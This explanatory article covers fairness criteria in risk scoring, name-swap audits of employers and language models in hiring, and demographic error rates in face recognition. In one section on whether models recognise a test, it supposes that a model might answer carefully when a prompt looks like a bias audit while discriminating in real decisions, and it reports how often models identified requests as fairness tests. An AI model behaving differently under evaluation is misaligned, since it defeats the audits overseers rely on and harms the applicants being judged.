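Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, argued for equal error rates. Their main criterion, equalized odds, requires the same false positive and false negative rates in every group. They proposed meeting it by giving each group its own decision threshold, partly random where necessary.

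The court could do this by leaving decisions about group A unchanged and raising group B's false positive rate to 30%. It would release 9% of the flagged people in group B at random and detain 21% of the unflagged ones. It would still detain 210 of the 300 who reoffend, but also 210 people who do not, up from 90. Nobody in group A would be better off. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in such losses, because they give the decision maker a reason to collect better information about the group whose behaviour is harder to predict. That is plausible for a lender, which loses money on its own mistakes, but in a court most of the harm would fall on the 120 extra people in jail.

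Hardt and colleagues also offer a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which applies only to people with the favourable outcome, such as borrowers who would repay. The tool in the hiring example already satisfies it, since it selects 70% of the suited people in each group. For defendants, the favourable outcome is not reoffending, so equal opportunity requires equal false positive rates. To lower group A's rate to 13% while keeping precision at 70%, the court could release a random 57% of the people flagged in group A, but it would then miss 70% of that group's reoffenders. Chouldechova found that the same approach would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants in the COMPAS data to about 70%. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let precision differ between groups.

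Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), argue for estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying one threshold to everybody. In the example, the court detains everyone who scores 70% and nobody who scores 30%, whatever their group. Group A has more false positives because more of its members score 70%. The advantage is that two people with the same risk always get the same decision, which the random releases above would not guarantee.

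But calibration alone is a weak safeguard. A vendor that ignored everything except group membership would score everyone in group A at 50% and everyone in group B at 30%. Those scores are calibrated, yet a threshold of 40% would jail everyone in group A and no one in group B. The case for a single threshold therefore depends on how well the score distinguishes between people within each group.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness in 2012. It requires that similar people receive similar treatment, with a measure of similarity designed for the task. If defendants are similar when they have the same score, the single threshold passes in this example. With finer scores it would fail, because people at 49% and 51% would get opposite decisions. If defendants are similar when they will behave the same way, the single threshold fails, since people who will not reoffend have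 a 30% chance of detention in one group and 13% in the other. People who disagree about what is fair can therefore still disagree about which measure of similarity to use, and Hardt and colleagues point out that a suitable one can be difficult to find.

Another objection is that the conflict matters less than errors in the label, because the data record arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose that half of each group reoffends, but the police arrest all 500 reoffenders in group A and only 300 of the 500 in group B. The recorded base rates would still be 50% and 30%. If the 200 reoffenders who escaped arrest are equally common among the flagged and unflagged people with no recorded arrest, the system flags 70% of reoffenders in group A and 47% in group B. The false positive rates are still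 30% and 13%. Because the true base rates are equal, neither theorem makes these gaps unavoidable.

The example assumes an extreme difference in policing, and no one can tell from arrest records how closely Broward County resembled it. But this objection is more fundamental than the others because it casts doubt on both Northpointe's precision figures and ProPublica's error rates.

Rebalancing the data does not reliably avoid the problem. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to make the base rates equal. The result appeared fair on the usual measures, but a gap of about 10% remained when they checked it against data from audit studies.

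### How much disparity is unavoidable

The theorems apply only when base rates differ. The earlier hiring example had equal base rates, so an employer could not cite Chouldechova or Kleinberg to defend rejecting 36% of suited women but only 10% of suited men.

Even when base rates differ, the size of the disparity depends on how accurate the system is. If precision in the court example rose to 90% and the false negative rate fell to 10%, the false positive rates would be 10% and 4%, and the gap would shrink from 17 percentage points to 6.

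For yes-or-no decisions, Matsui Smola and Smola calculated a minimum for the sum of the gap in selection rates between two groups and the larger of the gaps in their true positive and false positive rates. This sum cannot be less than the gap in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true positive and false positive rates in either group. That difference measures how much better than random the decisions are.

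By ProPublica's counts, the COMPAS gaps between Black and white defendants in selection rates and false positive rates had to total at least about 3.5 percentage points. The actual gaps were 24 and 21 points, or about 45 in total. Matsui Smola and Smola reached the minimum on COMPAS data with a separate, partly random threshold for each race. Their minimum does not take precision into account, though. With equal error rates, a higher-risk rating would have been noticeably less reliable for white defendants than for Black defendants. So most of the disparity ProPublica found was avoidable, but only by giving up the near-equal precision that Northpointe defended.

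Few people would insist on exactly equal rates, and allowing small differences can greatly reduce the conflict. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) looked for selections in which precision and both error rates were nearly equal across groups. They tried 32 combinations of an outcome and a characteristic such as sex or race, drawn from five real datasets, and found suitable selections for 29 of them. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites results of this kind as evidence that the theorems overstate the conflict in practice. But Bell and colleagues chose their selections using the true outcomes, which a working system does not have, so they showed that nearly fair selections exist but not how to train a model to find them.

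A tolerance of five points would not be enough in the court example. Suppose a higher threshold raised group A's precision to 75% and its false negative rate to 35%. Its false positive rate would fall to 22%, still nine points above group B's. But if precision were 85% in group A and 80% in group B, the groups could differ by no more than five points on all three measures. This fits a second theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues, that the three conditions can hold almost exactly only if base rates are almost equal or prediction is almost perfect.

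Base rates can also change. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, modelled people who decide whether to comply with a rule based on what they stand to gain or lose. In their model, an institution could equalize the error rates and then adjust the penalties until both groups complied at the same rate, which would also equalize precision. But people who received the same decision might then face different penalties depending on their group, which would be disparate treatment if the groups were races or sexes.

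Which measure should take priority depends on how the decision affects people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive jails someone who would not have offended, and equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads only to a second look. For hiring, Matsui Smola and Smola suggest that equal selection rates may matter most. An employer can check selection rates without knowing who would have done the job well, which helps when the data on job performance is doubtful, but equal rates do not rule out bias.

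## Experiments that change only the applicant's name

Fairness measures do not conflict when two groups have the same qualifications, and a correspondence audit creates such groups. Researchers send employers applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually the name, and count the replies. Economists designed the method to test human employers, and researchers now use the same kind of applications to test language models.

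### The human baseline

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, administrative, clerical and customer-service jobs in Boston and Chicago. They sent most employers four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave one of each pair a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Résumés with white names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with Black names 6.45%, a gap equal to the effect of about eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate for white names from 8.5% to 10.8% but made little difference for Black names (6.2% and 6.7%).

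For 83% of the advertisements, no applicant got a call. White applicants got more calls for 8.4% of them and Black applicants for 3.5%. The bias became visible only when the results were combined, which is why audits need thousands of applications.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. Within 30 days the companies contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The contact rate for applicants over 40 was 0.6 percentage points lower than for younger applicants.

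Men and women heard back equally often on average, but individual companies differed widely. Some favoured men and others favoured women, and the gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies. The race gap varied less (1.9 points) and mostly favoured white applicants. A fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. An applicant whom one company rejected because of her name could therefore still be treated fairly by another. The gaps were similar among companies that used different outside firms to run their hiring websites, so Kline and colleagues thought screening software was unlikely to explain the differences between companies.

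A name is an imperfect signal of race, because some employers won't notice it and others may read it as a sign of social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked whether class mattered by comparing each name's callback rate with the education of mothers who gave their children that name, and found little relationship. Kline and colleagues found no significant differences in callback rates between first names within the same race and sex. Neither audit followed applicants past the first contact, so they didn't measure who would have got the job.

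### Ranking résumés by similarity

Some hiring tools use an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers in such a way that texts with related meanings get similar lists. To compare a résumé with a job description, the software treats the two lists, a and b, as arrows and calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. The result is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The employer then reads the résumés with the highest scores.

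Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tried this with three openly available embedding models, 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They put a first name and the surname Williams at the top of each résumé, selected the 10% of résumés most similar to each job description, and tested whether the groups were equally represented among them.

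Each of the 27 tests for gender covered one model and one occupation. Men's names were favoured in 14 tests and women's names in 3, with no significant difference in the other 10. In the tests for race, White-associated names were favoured in 85.1% and Black-associated names in 8.6%. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), by Wilson and Caliskan, summarises more lopsided results for combinations of race and sex. White men's names were favoured over Black men's names in every test, and Black men's names were favoured over Black women's names in only 4 of 27 tests (14.8%).

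The 85.1% is a share of tests, not of applicants. When a test counts many selections, even a small gap can be statistically significant, so the figure does not measure how many more white applicants the models would pick.

The result also depends on how common the names are. In the main experiment, the white names appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black men's names in a large collection of text, which roughly matches the population. When Wilson and Caliskan matched the frequencies differently, the race favored in most tests could change. Part of the preference for white names may therefore be a preference for names that are common in text. A Black applicant with a rare name would still be at a disadvantage, but the developer would have a different problem to fix. Shortening the résumés increased the number of biased outcomes by 22.2%, presumably because the name then made up more of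 the text.

### Asking a chat model for a decision

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* copies the field experiments most closely. Gao, Jiang and Yan gave 14 chat models about 6,000 real job postings and pairs of fictitious candidates. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screen for one candidate at a time. Each model judged 24,024 pairs that differed in race, and all but one also judged 48,048 pairs that differed in sex.

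Only pairs with two different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The difference of 510, divided by 24,024, gives the gap of 2.12 percentage points. To check for chance, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, where b and c are those two counts:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

This gives about 186, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

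Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names over white names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing so many models. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the 12 later models favoured women, by between 0.2 and 5.8 points, and the other two showed no clear gap. The most recent OpenAI model in the set, GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

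Gaps in percentage points are hard to compare when one model accepts nearly everyone and another rejects most people. The impact ratio, calculated here from callback rates, takes this into account. For the models it can be worked out from the overall callback rate and the gap:

| Who decided | Overall callback rate | Gap (percentage points) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan | 8% | 3.2 for white names | 0.67 |
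| Employers in Kline and colleagues | 24% | 2.1 for white names | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, race | 91% | 2.1 for white names | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, race | 42% | 3.0 for Black names | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, race | 78% | no clear gap | 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, sex | 91% | 1.9 for men | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, sex | 25% | 5.8 for women | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, sex | 81% | no clear gap | 1.00 |

GPT-3.5-turbo had almost the same race gap in percentage points as the employers that Kline and colleagues tested. But the model accepted 91% of candidates, while the employers contacted only 24%, so the ratio of its acceptance rates for Black and white candidates is much closer to 1. The gap looks larger when measured by rejections, because the model rejected Black candidates about a quarter more often than white ones. Claude 3 Haiku's gap is the only one in the set that fails the four-fifths rule, and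 it disadvantages men.

An average for all Black candidates can also hide opposite effects on men and women. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had several models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. They report in *AI in hiring*, their summary for VoxDev, that the models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men, even when qualifications were identical.

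### Why the audits disagree

These results are hard to reconcile. Wilson and Caliskan's models mostly preferred men, while the chat models mostly preferred women. An and colleagues found a penalty for Black men, while Gao and colleagues found that later models treated Black candidates as well as white ones or better. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé audits that disagreed even though they tested the same release of GPT-3.5. One reported extensive gender and racial bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation.

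Some of the disagreement comes from differences between models. An embedding model measures how similar two texts are, while a chat model has been post-trained to avoid prejudiced answers. The change of direction after 2023 also fits the evidence that post-training can make models favour women and Black applicants. But differences between models cannot explain two opposite findings about the same model release.

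An audit that compares only men's names with women's can miss the effect of adding any name. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with the same résumé without a name. One Gemini model rated an underqualified applicant for a fraud-related job lower when the résumé had a name, whether a man's or a woman's. A Claude model rated a well-qualified human-resources résumé higher when it had either a man's or a woman's name.

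Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, point out that the published audits use different models, résumés, names and outcome measures, so comparing them cannot show why their results conflict. They count an audit by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) among those that found favouritism toward women and minorities. They place *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024), which tested GPT on scoring and writing résumés, among those that found penalties for minority applicants. One proposed explanation was the form of the question. In an earlier study of charitable aid, models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking appeals side by side.

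### A test of the audits themselves

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the form of the question also mattered elsewhere by keeping the applications fixed and changing what they asked. They used 12 fictitious applicants in each of three fields (jobs, loans and urgent medical care) and gave each applicant 40 different names. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated each application from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected it, and ranked applications in groups of four. For each field and type of question, Vohra and Ravikiran compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white names, and women's names with men's, for a total of 36 planned contrasts.

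If names made no difference, 36 tests at the 5% level would still produce about two false positives on average. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sorts the tests by p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance. For any result to count as significant, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/36 (about 0.0014), or the two smallest both below 0.0028, or the three smallest all below 0.0042, and so on. None of the 36 contrasts was significant after this correction.

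A few differences came fairly close to significance. Black names got hiring ratings 0.047 points higher than white names (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.092) and lending ratings 0.045 points higher. A study with only one planned comparison could have reported either difference as a finding. When the models simply accepted or rejected job applicants, they accepted Black names 0.2 percentage points less often (interval −0.5 to 0.2). Results for women did not differ significantly from those for men in any field or format, and there was no sign that women fared worse when the models ranked applicants than when they rated them.

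A result like this is only as informative as the smallest gap the experiment could have found. The usual standard is a gap that the experiment would detect 80% of the time:

minimum detectable gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For accepting or rejecting job applicants, the standard error was 0.167 percentage points, so the limit was about 0.47 points. These were the limits for ratings and rankings of Black and white applicants:

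| Field | Rating (points on a five-point scale) | Ranking (positions in a list of four) |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.064 | 0.074 |
| Lending | 0.042 | 0.132 |
| Triage | 0.026 | 0.232 |

The hiring figure for rankings includes extra data that Vohra and Ravikiran collected after seeing their first result, which had a limit of 0.251. They also planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings to test whether the analysis would find them. The analysis measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it could not distinguish gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. The largest ranking penalty in the charity study was 0.067 positions. With the extra data, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a penalty that large for Black applicants in hiring, but not in lending or triage.

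The yes-or-no result is the most useful one for hiring. The experiment would almost certainly have found GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points if all five models had shared it, but if only one model had it, the average gap would have been about 0.42 points, just below the limit. The result also rests on 12 applicants, so the experiment could have missed a bias that appears only in certain occupations.

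### Whether models recognise a test

A model that gives careful answers whenever a prompt looks like a bias test could pass every audit and still discriminate when used for real decisions. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four identical applications under names of different races, every model gave all four the same rank every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases.

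Identical qualifications are a simpler explanation for these ties than a concealed preference. In the control condition, where the four applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, the models also tied every time and again described 89% of the requests as fairness tests. The instructions allowed ties, and equal ranks are the sensible answer for identical qualifications. But every request both contained equally qualified applicants and was recognisable as a test, so the experiment can't establish which of the two produced the ties. Either way, the ties don't show how the models would treat real applicants.

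Vohra and Ravikiran therefore took their ranking results from disguised groups, in which the applications also differed in quality and each race appeared equally often at every quality level. When the models answered in their own words, they described only 2% of these groups as fairness tests. When the researchers listed "a test of fairness or demographic bias" among several options, the models chose it for 70% of the disguised groups. But they also chose it for 74% of groups in which every name suggested the same race and sex, so the high rate was mostly a result of listing the option. The models never described single applications, the format Gao and colleagues used, as fairness tests unless that option was listed.

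### Order and accidental mismatches

The first applicant in a disguised group ranked 0.11 positions better than the same application would have elsewhere in the list. That is about twice the largest demographic effect in the rankings, although the estimates are too uncertain to show which effect was larger. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found the opposite order effect. The study gave four other models résumés for 14 jobs in India, with qualifications added to or removed from some of the résumés. All four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time when it came first.

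The order of applications could disadvantage a group if it is related to a protected characteristic, for example because the software sorts by surname, but not if the employer shuffles the list. Order can also distort an audit that always puts the white name first. Neither study gives a general rule for which end of a list models favour, so an employer would have to test its own model or run each comparison in both orders.

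Vohra and Ravikiran's own experiment also contained a mistake. When they reworded the instructions, Black names scored 0.32 points lower than white ones. This was because their schedule for assigning names had put Black names on weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications had averaged 2.96 and the ones with white names 3.39. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications, the effect of the rewording shrank to 0.01 points. Auditors who skipped this check would have reported substantial racial bias when the gap came from how the names were assigned.

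### Age, and rejection by every model

Most of these audits examined only race and sex. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, added age and asked what happens to an applicant when many employers use similar models. They compared ten open models, each from a different developer, before and after post-training. Each prompt described a vacancy and two candidates from the same occupation, and the model had to choose one for a callback. Bone and colleagues made eight versions of each candidate by changing the name and graduation year to signal that the candidate was Black or white, male or female, and aged 22 to 35 or 45 to 58.

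After post-training, all ten models chose the older version less often than the younger one, by between 1.2 and 12.7 percentage points. Compared with their pre-trained versions, the models shifted against older candidates by an average of 3.6 points, and eight of the ten moved in that direction. IBM's Granite 4 had no age gap before post-training and a 10-point gap afterwards. In the OLMo models, whose developers publish intermediate versions, the age bias came from the stage that trains on example answers. That stage also improved the models' choice of candidates the most.

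Models generally favoured Black candidates and women, and post-training increased these average preferences by 1.1 to 1.5 points. A few models account for most of the increase. Gemma 3 and Granite 4 penalised Black candidates by about 7 points before post-training and hardly at all afterwards. Without these two models, the average preference on race barely changed. Nemotron Nano 3's preference for women grew from 3.3 to 9.8 points.

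The age result is more consistent than the others but harder to interpret, because an earlier graduation year next to the same jobs and skills might suggest a slower career, whereas a name should have no bearing on the job. The penalty also can't be compared directly with the 0.6 points in Kline and colleagues' field experiment, because in a choice between two candidates one always loses.

Bone and colleagues then measured systemic rejection, which they call systemic exclusion. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models gave that candidate less than a 50% chance of a callback. If each model rejected half of all candidates independently, the share excluded would be

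(10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ = 11 / 1,024 ≈ 1.1%

because there are ten ways for exactly nine models to reject someone and one way for all ten to do so. If all the models made identical choices, about half of the candidates would be excluded. The actual share was 5.6% for the pre-trained models and 17.3% for the post-trained ones.

Most of that increase came from the post-trained models agreeing more about which candidate suited the job, not from bias. The measured fit between candidate and vacancy explained 16.5% of the variation in their choices, up from 9.3%. Employers want this improvement, but it also means that all the models reject the same people. Fit cannot explain the effect of age, because the versions differed only in age. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones.

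Bone and colleagues conclude that post-training worsened inequality between groups, which is true in percentage points but not as a ratio. The gap between the most and least excluded of the eight groups grew from 5.4 points (8.3% and 2.9%) to 9.5 points (21.7% and 12.2%). The ratio of the highest rate to the lowest fell from about 2.9 to 1.8, because exclusion rose for every group.

The experiment probably overstates how often this would happen to real applicants. All ten models compared the candidate with the same rival, so a candidate paired with a very strong rival could lose ten times, whereas a person who applies to ten companies meets different competitors at each. The models were also fairly small, at 14 to 35 billion parameters, and read short structured profiles. The concern is still plausible, because Kline and colleagues found that biases differed between employers, and a shared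 model would make those biases more alike.

### Cues other than names

Post-trained models may treat people differently depending on whether a prompt states their group or only implies it. Vohra and Ravikiran cite a study in *Nature* by Hofmann and colleagues (2024), which found that models treated people better when the prompt stated their group than when dialect conveyed it. This resembles the finding that post-training suppressed openly racist statements but not associations with the bare words "black" and "white". A name is somewhere in between, since it suggests a group without stating it. An audit that changes only names might therefore miss bias against an applicant's written dialect.

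*Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites evidence that human employers also infer sex from other signals when a résumé has no name. In one study it cites, women who used less feminine language in cover letters were less likely to be hired for male-dominated jobs.

Roy and colleagues tested surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that the constitution protects. They found no significant effect on scores in any of the four models they tested. A parallel test with first names common among five racial and ethnic groups in the United States produced 29 significant differences, all in Nemotron-3-Ultra. For example, the same orthopaedic surgeon received a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

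The results were very different when Roy and colleagues had the models invent people. Fewer than 1 in 400 of the names generated for orthopaedic surgeons were women's, compared with more than 90% of those for obstetricians and gynaecologists. Names associated with the protected castes and tribes made up 8% to 11% of the total, although these groups are about 29% of India's population. So a model can produce strong stereotypes about who does a job even when the name on a finished résumé has little effect on the score it gives. An employer who used such a model to write sample candidates for training recruiters would get stereotyped candidates.

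### What a name swap cannot show about a product

Name-swapping experiments test for disparate treatment by measuring whether the same application does worse under another identity. They cannot detect disparate impact caused by anything else on the résumé. The warehouse company's model never read names, but it recommended nine times as many men as women because of a proxy. Changing "Greg" to "Emily" would leave every score the same, so the audit would show no gap.

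A model can also show no gap because it hardly distinguishes between applicants. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a suitable résumé for each of their 14 jobs. Nemotron-3-Ultra's score out of 100 fell in all 14 cases, but its yes-or-no recommendation became less favourable in only two. MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score for one software engineer from 72 to 59.5 but still shortlisted him every time. If removing three required qualifications does not change an answer, changing a name is unlikely to do so. Audits of yes-or-no decisions therefore need to check that the model's decisions respond to qualifications at all.

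Scores alone don't solve the problem, because the effect of a small gap depends on the threshold. The score that best separated each model's acceptances from its rejections ranged from 53 to 73 across the four models.

A commercial product adds steps. It may extract skills from the résumé before any model processes it, remove the name, ask screening questions or combine several scores. A recruiter may then follow or overrule the result. Researchers who send a prompt to a chat model test none of these steps. In 2024 Wilson and Caliskan knew of no external audit for race or gender bias in AI résumé-screening products, most of which are closed to outsiders. A vendor's own records can show how the complete product treats real applicants.

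## Laboratory tests of face recognition

Testers can count the mistakes of face recognition software directly, because two photographs either show the same person or do not. Mistakes in hiring decisions are harder to count, because it is often impossible to establish which applicant deserved the job.

### From a photograph to a score

The software first finds the face in a photograph and straightens it. A neural network then converts the face into a template, a list of numbers similar to those that embedding models make from résumés. The software compares two templates to calculate a similarity score, and if the score reaches the threshold, it treats the photographs as showing the same person.

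The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* explains that developers train the network on pairs of photographs. Training adjusts the network to raise the score when both photographs show the same person and to lower it when they show different people. The finished network can compare people who were not in the training data.

Each developer chooses its own scale for the score, so a threshold of 0.8 on one product does not mean that the software is 80% sure, and another product may need a threshold of 3,500.

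### One comparison or a whole database

In verification, the software compares two photographs, such as one taken of a traveller at a border gate and the one in the passport. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that reach the threshold for a match.

In a search, the software compares one photograph, the probe, with a database of faces, the gallery. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return at least one face scoring at or above the threshold.

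A search gives the software many chances to be wrong. If the comparisons are independent, a gallery of N people gives

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

which is close to N × FMR when the result is small. An FMR of one in a million sounds negligible, but with 100,000 people in the gallery it produces a false result in about one search in ten.

The make-up of the gallery matters too. If FMRᵢⱼ is the rate at which people from group i falsely match people from group j, and the gallery contains nⱼ people from group j, then NIST (2022) approximates the rate for group i by adding up over all the groups:

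FPIRᵢ ≈ Σⱼ FMRᵢⱼ × nⱼ

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives the example of a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. It assumes that two different women falsely match once in 100,000 comparisons, two different men once in 10 million, and a woman and a man never. Multiplying each rate by the number of people of that sex in the gallery gives a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of about 20% for women and 0.8% for men, although women make up a fifth of the gallery. This calculation does not work for every product, because some adjust their scores to the gallery or search it without comparing every face.

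Police systems have often used no threshold and returned a fixed number of faces, say 50, for an officer to look through. Every search for someone outside the gallery then returns false matches, so the FPIR is 100% for every group. The outcome then depends on how well the officer rejects those matches.

### Guessing a person's sex is a different task

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial programs that classify a person as a man or a woman from a single photograph. The programs were least accurate for darker-skinned women. People often cite the paper as evidence that face recognition is biased, but it did not test face recognition.

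Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, objected to using the error rates of face classification programs as evidence about face recognition. A classification program assigns one photograph to a built-in category, whereas a recognition program compares templates made from two photographs. A classification program that labels a woman as a man has not matched her to another person, so its error rate does not measure how often a police search will suggest the wrong suspect. The two kinds of program could still share a cause of error, such as too few training photographs of Black women, and NIST ran its own tests to find out whether recognition programs had similar problems.

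### What NIST has found since 2019

Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms, most of them commercial, on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by less than a factor of 3. On good photographs from immigration applications, false positives were most common for people born in East Africa, West Africa and East Asia, and least common for people born in Eastern Europe. False positives were also more common for women than for men, and for children and the elderly than for middle-aged adults.

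In US police mugshots, the software missed matches (false negatives) more often for Asian and American Indian people than for white and Black people. A study that counted only false negatives in mugshots would therefore have found no disadvantage for Black people compared with white people, even though Black people had higher false positive rates.

Not every algorithm had these gaps. Some highly accurate search algorithms showed no detectable difference in false positives.

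Error rates still varied widely in NIST's search results of December 2025. NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women returned a false match, and applied that threshold to everyone. In its chart of 38 algorithms, the median rate of false matches with someone of the same sex and region was about 8% for East Asian women, 4% for West African women and 1% for East Asian men. For one algorithm that NIST gave as an example, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for East European women. For another, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for East European women.

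Part of these gaps comes from the gallery, which contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. Dividing each median rate by the number of people in the group gives a rough false match rate per comparison. This rate was about 12 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women, and about 50 times as high for West African women as for East European women. The adjustment reverses the order of East Asian and West African women, so a police force whose gallery contained equal numbers of each group could expect West African women to have the highest false match rate.

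Verification results from 2026 also show large gaps. Patrick Grother of NIST reported in a talk, *Face Recognition* (2026), that one algorithm falsely matched men aged 20 to 35 from Eastern Europe about once in 24,000 comparisons and men of the same age from West Africa about once in 1,550. At the same threshold, the same algorithm falsely matched Nigerian women over 65 with each other about once in 72 comparisons, according to NIST's 2025 slides. In September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that such gaps persisted in NIST's latest verification results.

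### The Police National Database

Britain's Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people taken in police custody. Police run around 25,000 face searches on the database each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the face recognition software. An officer typically submits a still from a security camera or a phone, and the software returns similar faces from the database. Police use a version of the software that the company Cognitec released in 2020.

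*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, describes a test of that version. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets to search a gallery of about 180,000 custody photographs, which had equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. When the gallery included another photograph of the volunteer, the software ranked it first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The laboratory then ran 3,914 searches with the volunteer's photograph removed from the gallery, so any result was false.

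The results depended heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold | True matches found | FPIR, white | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The public controversy was about the figures for a threshold of 0.80. At that threshold, 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database would produce 0.4 false results for white subjects, 4 for Black men and 99 for Black women. The average for Black subjects, 55 per 1,000, therefore comes almost entirely from the false results for women.

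The press and the government described this threshold differently. The Morning Star attributed the figures to the tool's "lower setting", although the laboratory also tested lower thresholds and found much higher error rates. The Home Office did not give the setting, but wrote that "at the operational setting used by police" the software was more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

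The laboratory did not state which threshold police use either, but according to the Home Office's summary, the software found the true match in over 99% of searches at the police setting. In the table, it achieves that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. If the police setting is in that range, its false positive rates were at least about as high as the published ones.

The gap is far too large to be chance, but its size is uncertain. The rate for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 5% to 15%. For white subjects, the standard error is as large as the rate itself, as would happen if a single false match produced the whole figure. It would therefore be much too precise to say that Black women face 250 times the risk.

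A false result harms the person whose custody photograph is returned, not the person in the probe image. The two usually belong to the same demographic group, so who is harmed also depends on whom police search for. The National Physical Laboratory estimated the demographic makeup of false top results if the probes had the same mix of people as national arrests, using a threshold of 0.70 and its balanced gallery. Black women account for about 1% of arrests but would make up 9% of the false top results, while white men account for 69% of arrests and would make up 29%.

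### The threshold raised and lowered again

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police leaders received the laboratory's findings of bias in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published the test. The National Police Chiefs' Council then raised the threshold to a level that greatly reduced the bias, and the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. The council reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were losing investigative leads.

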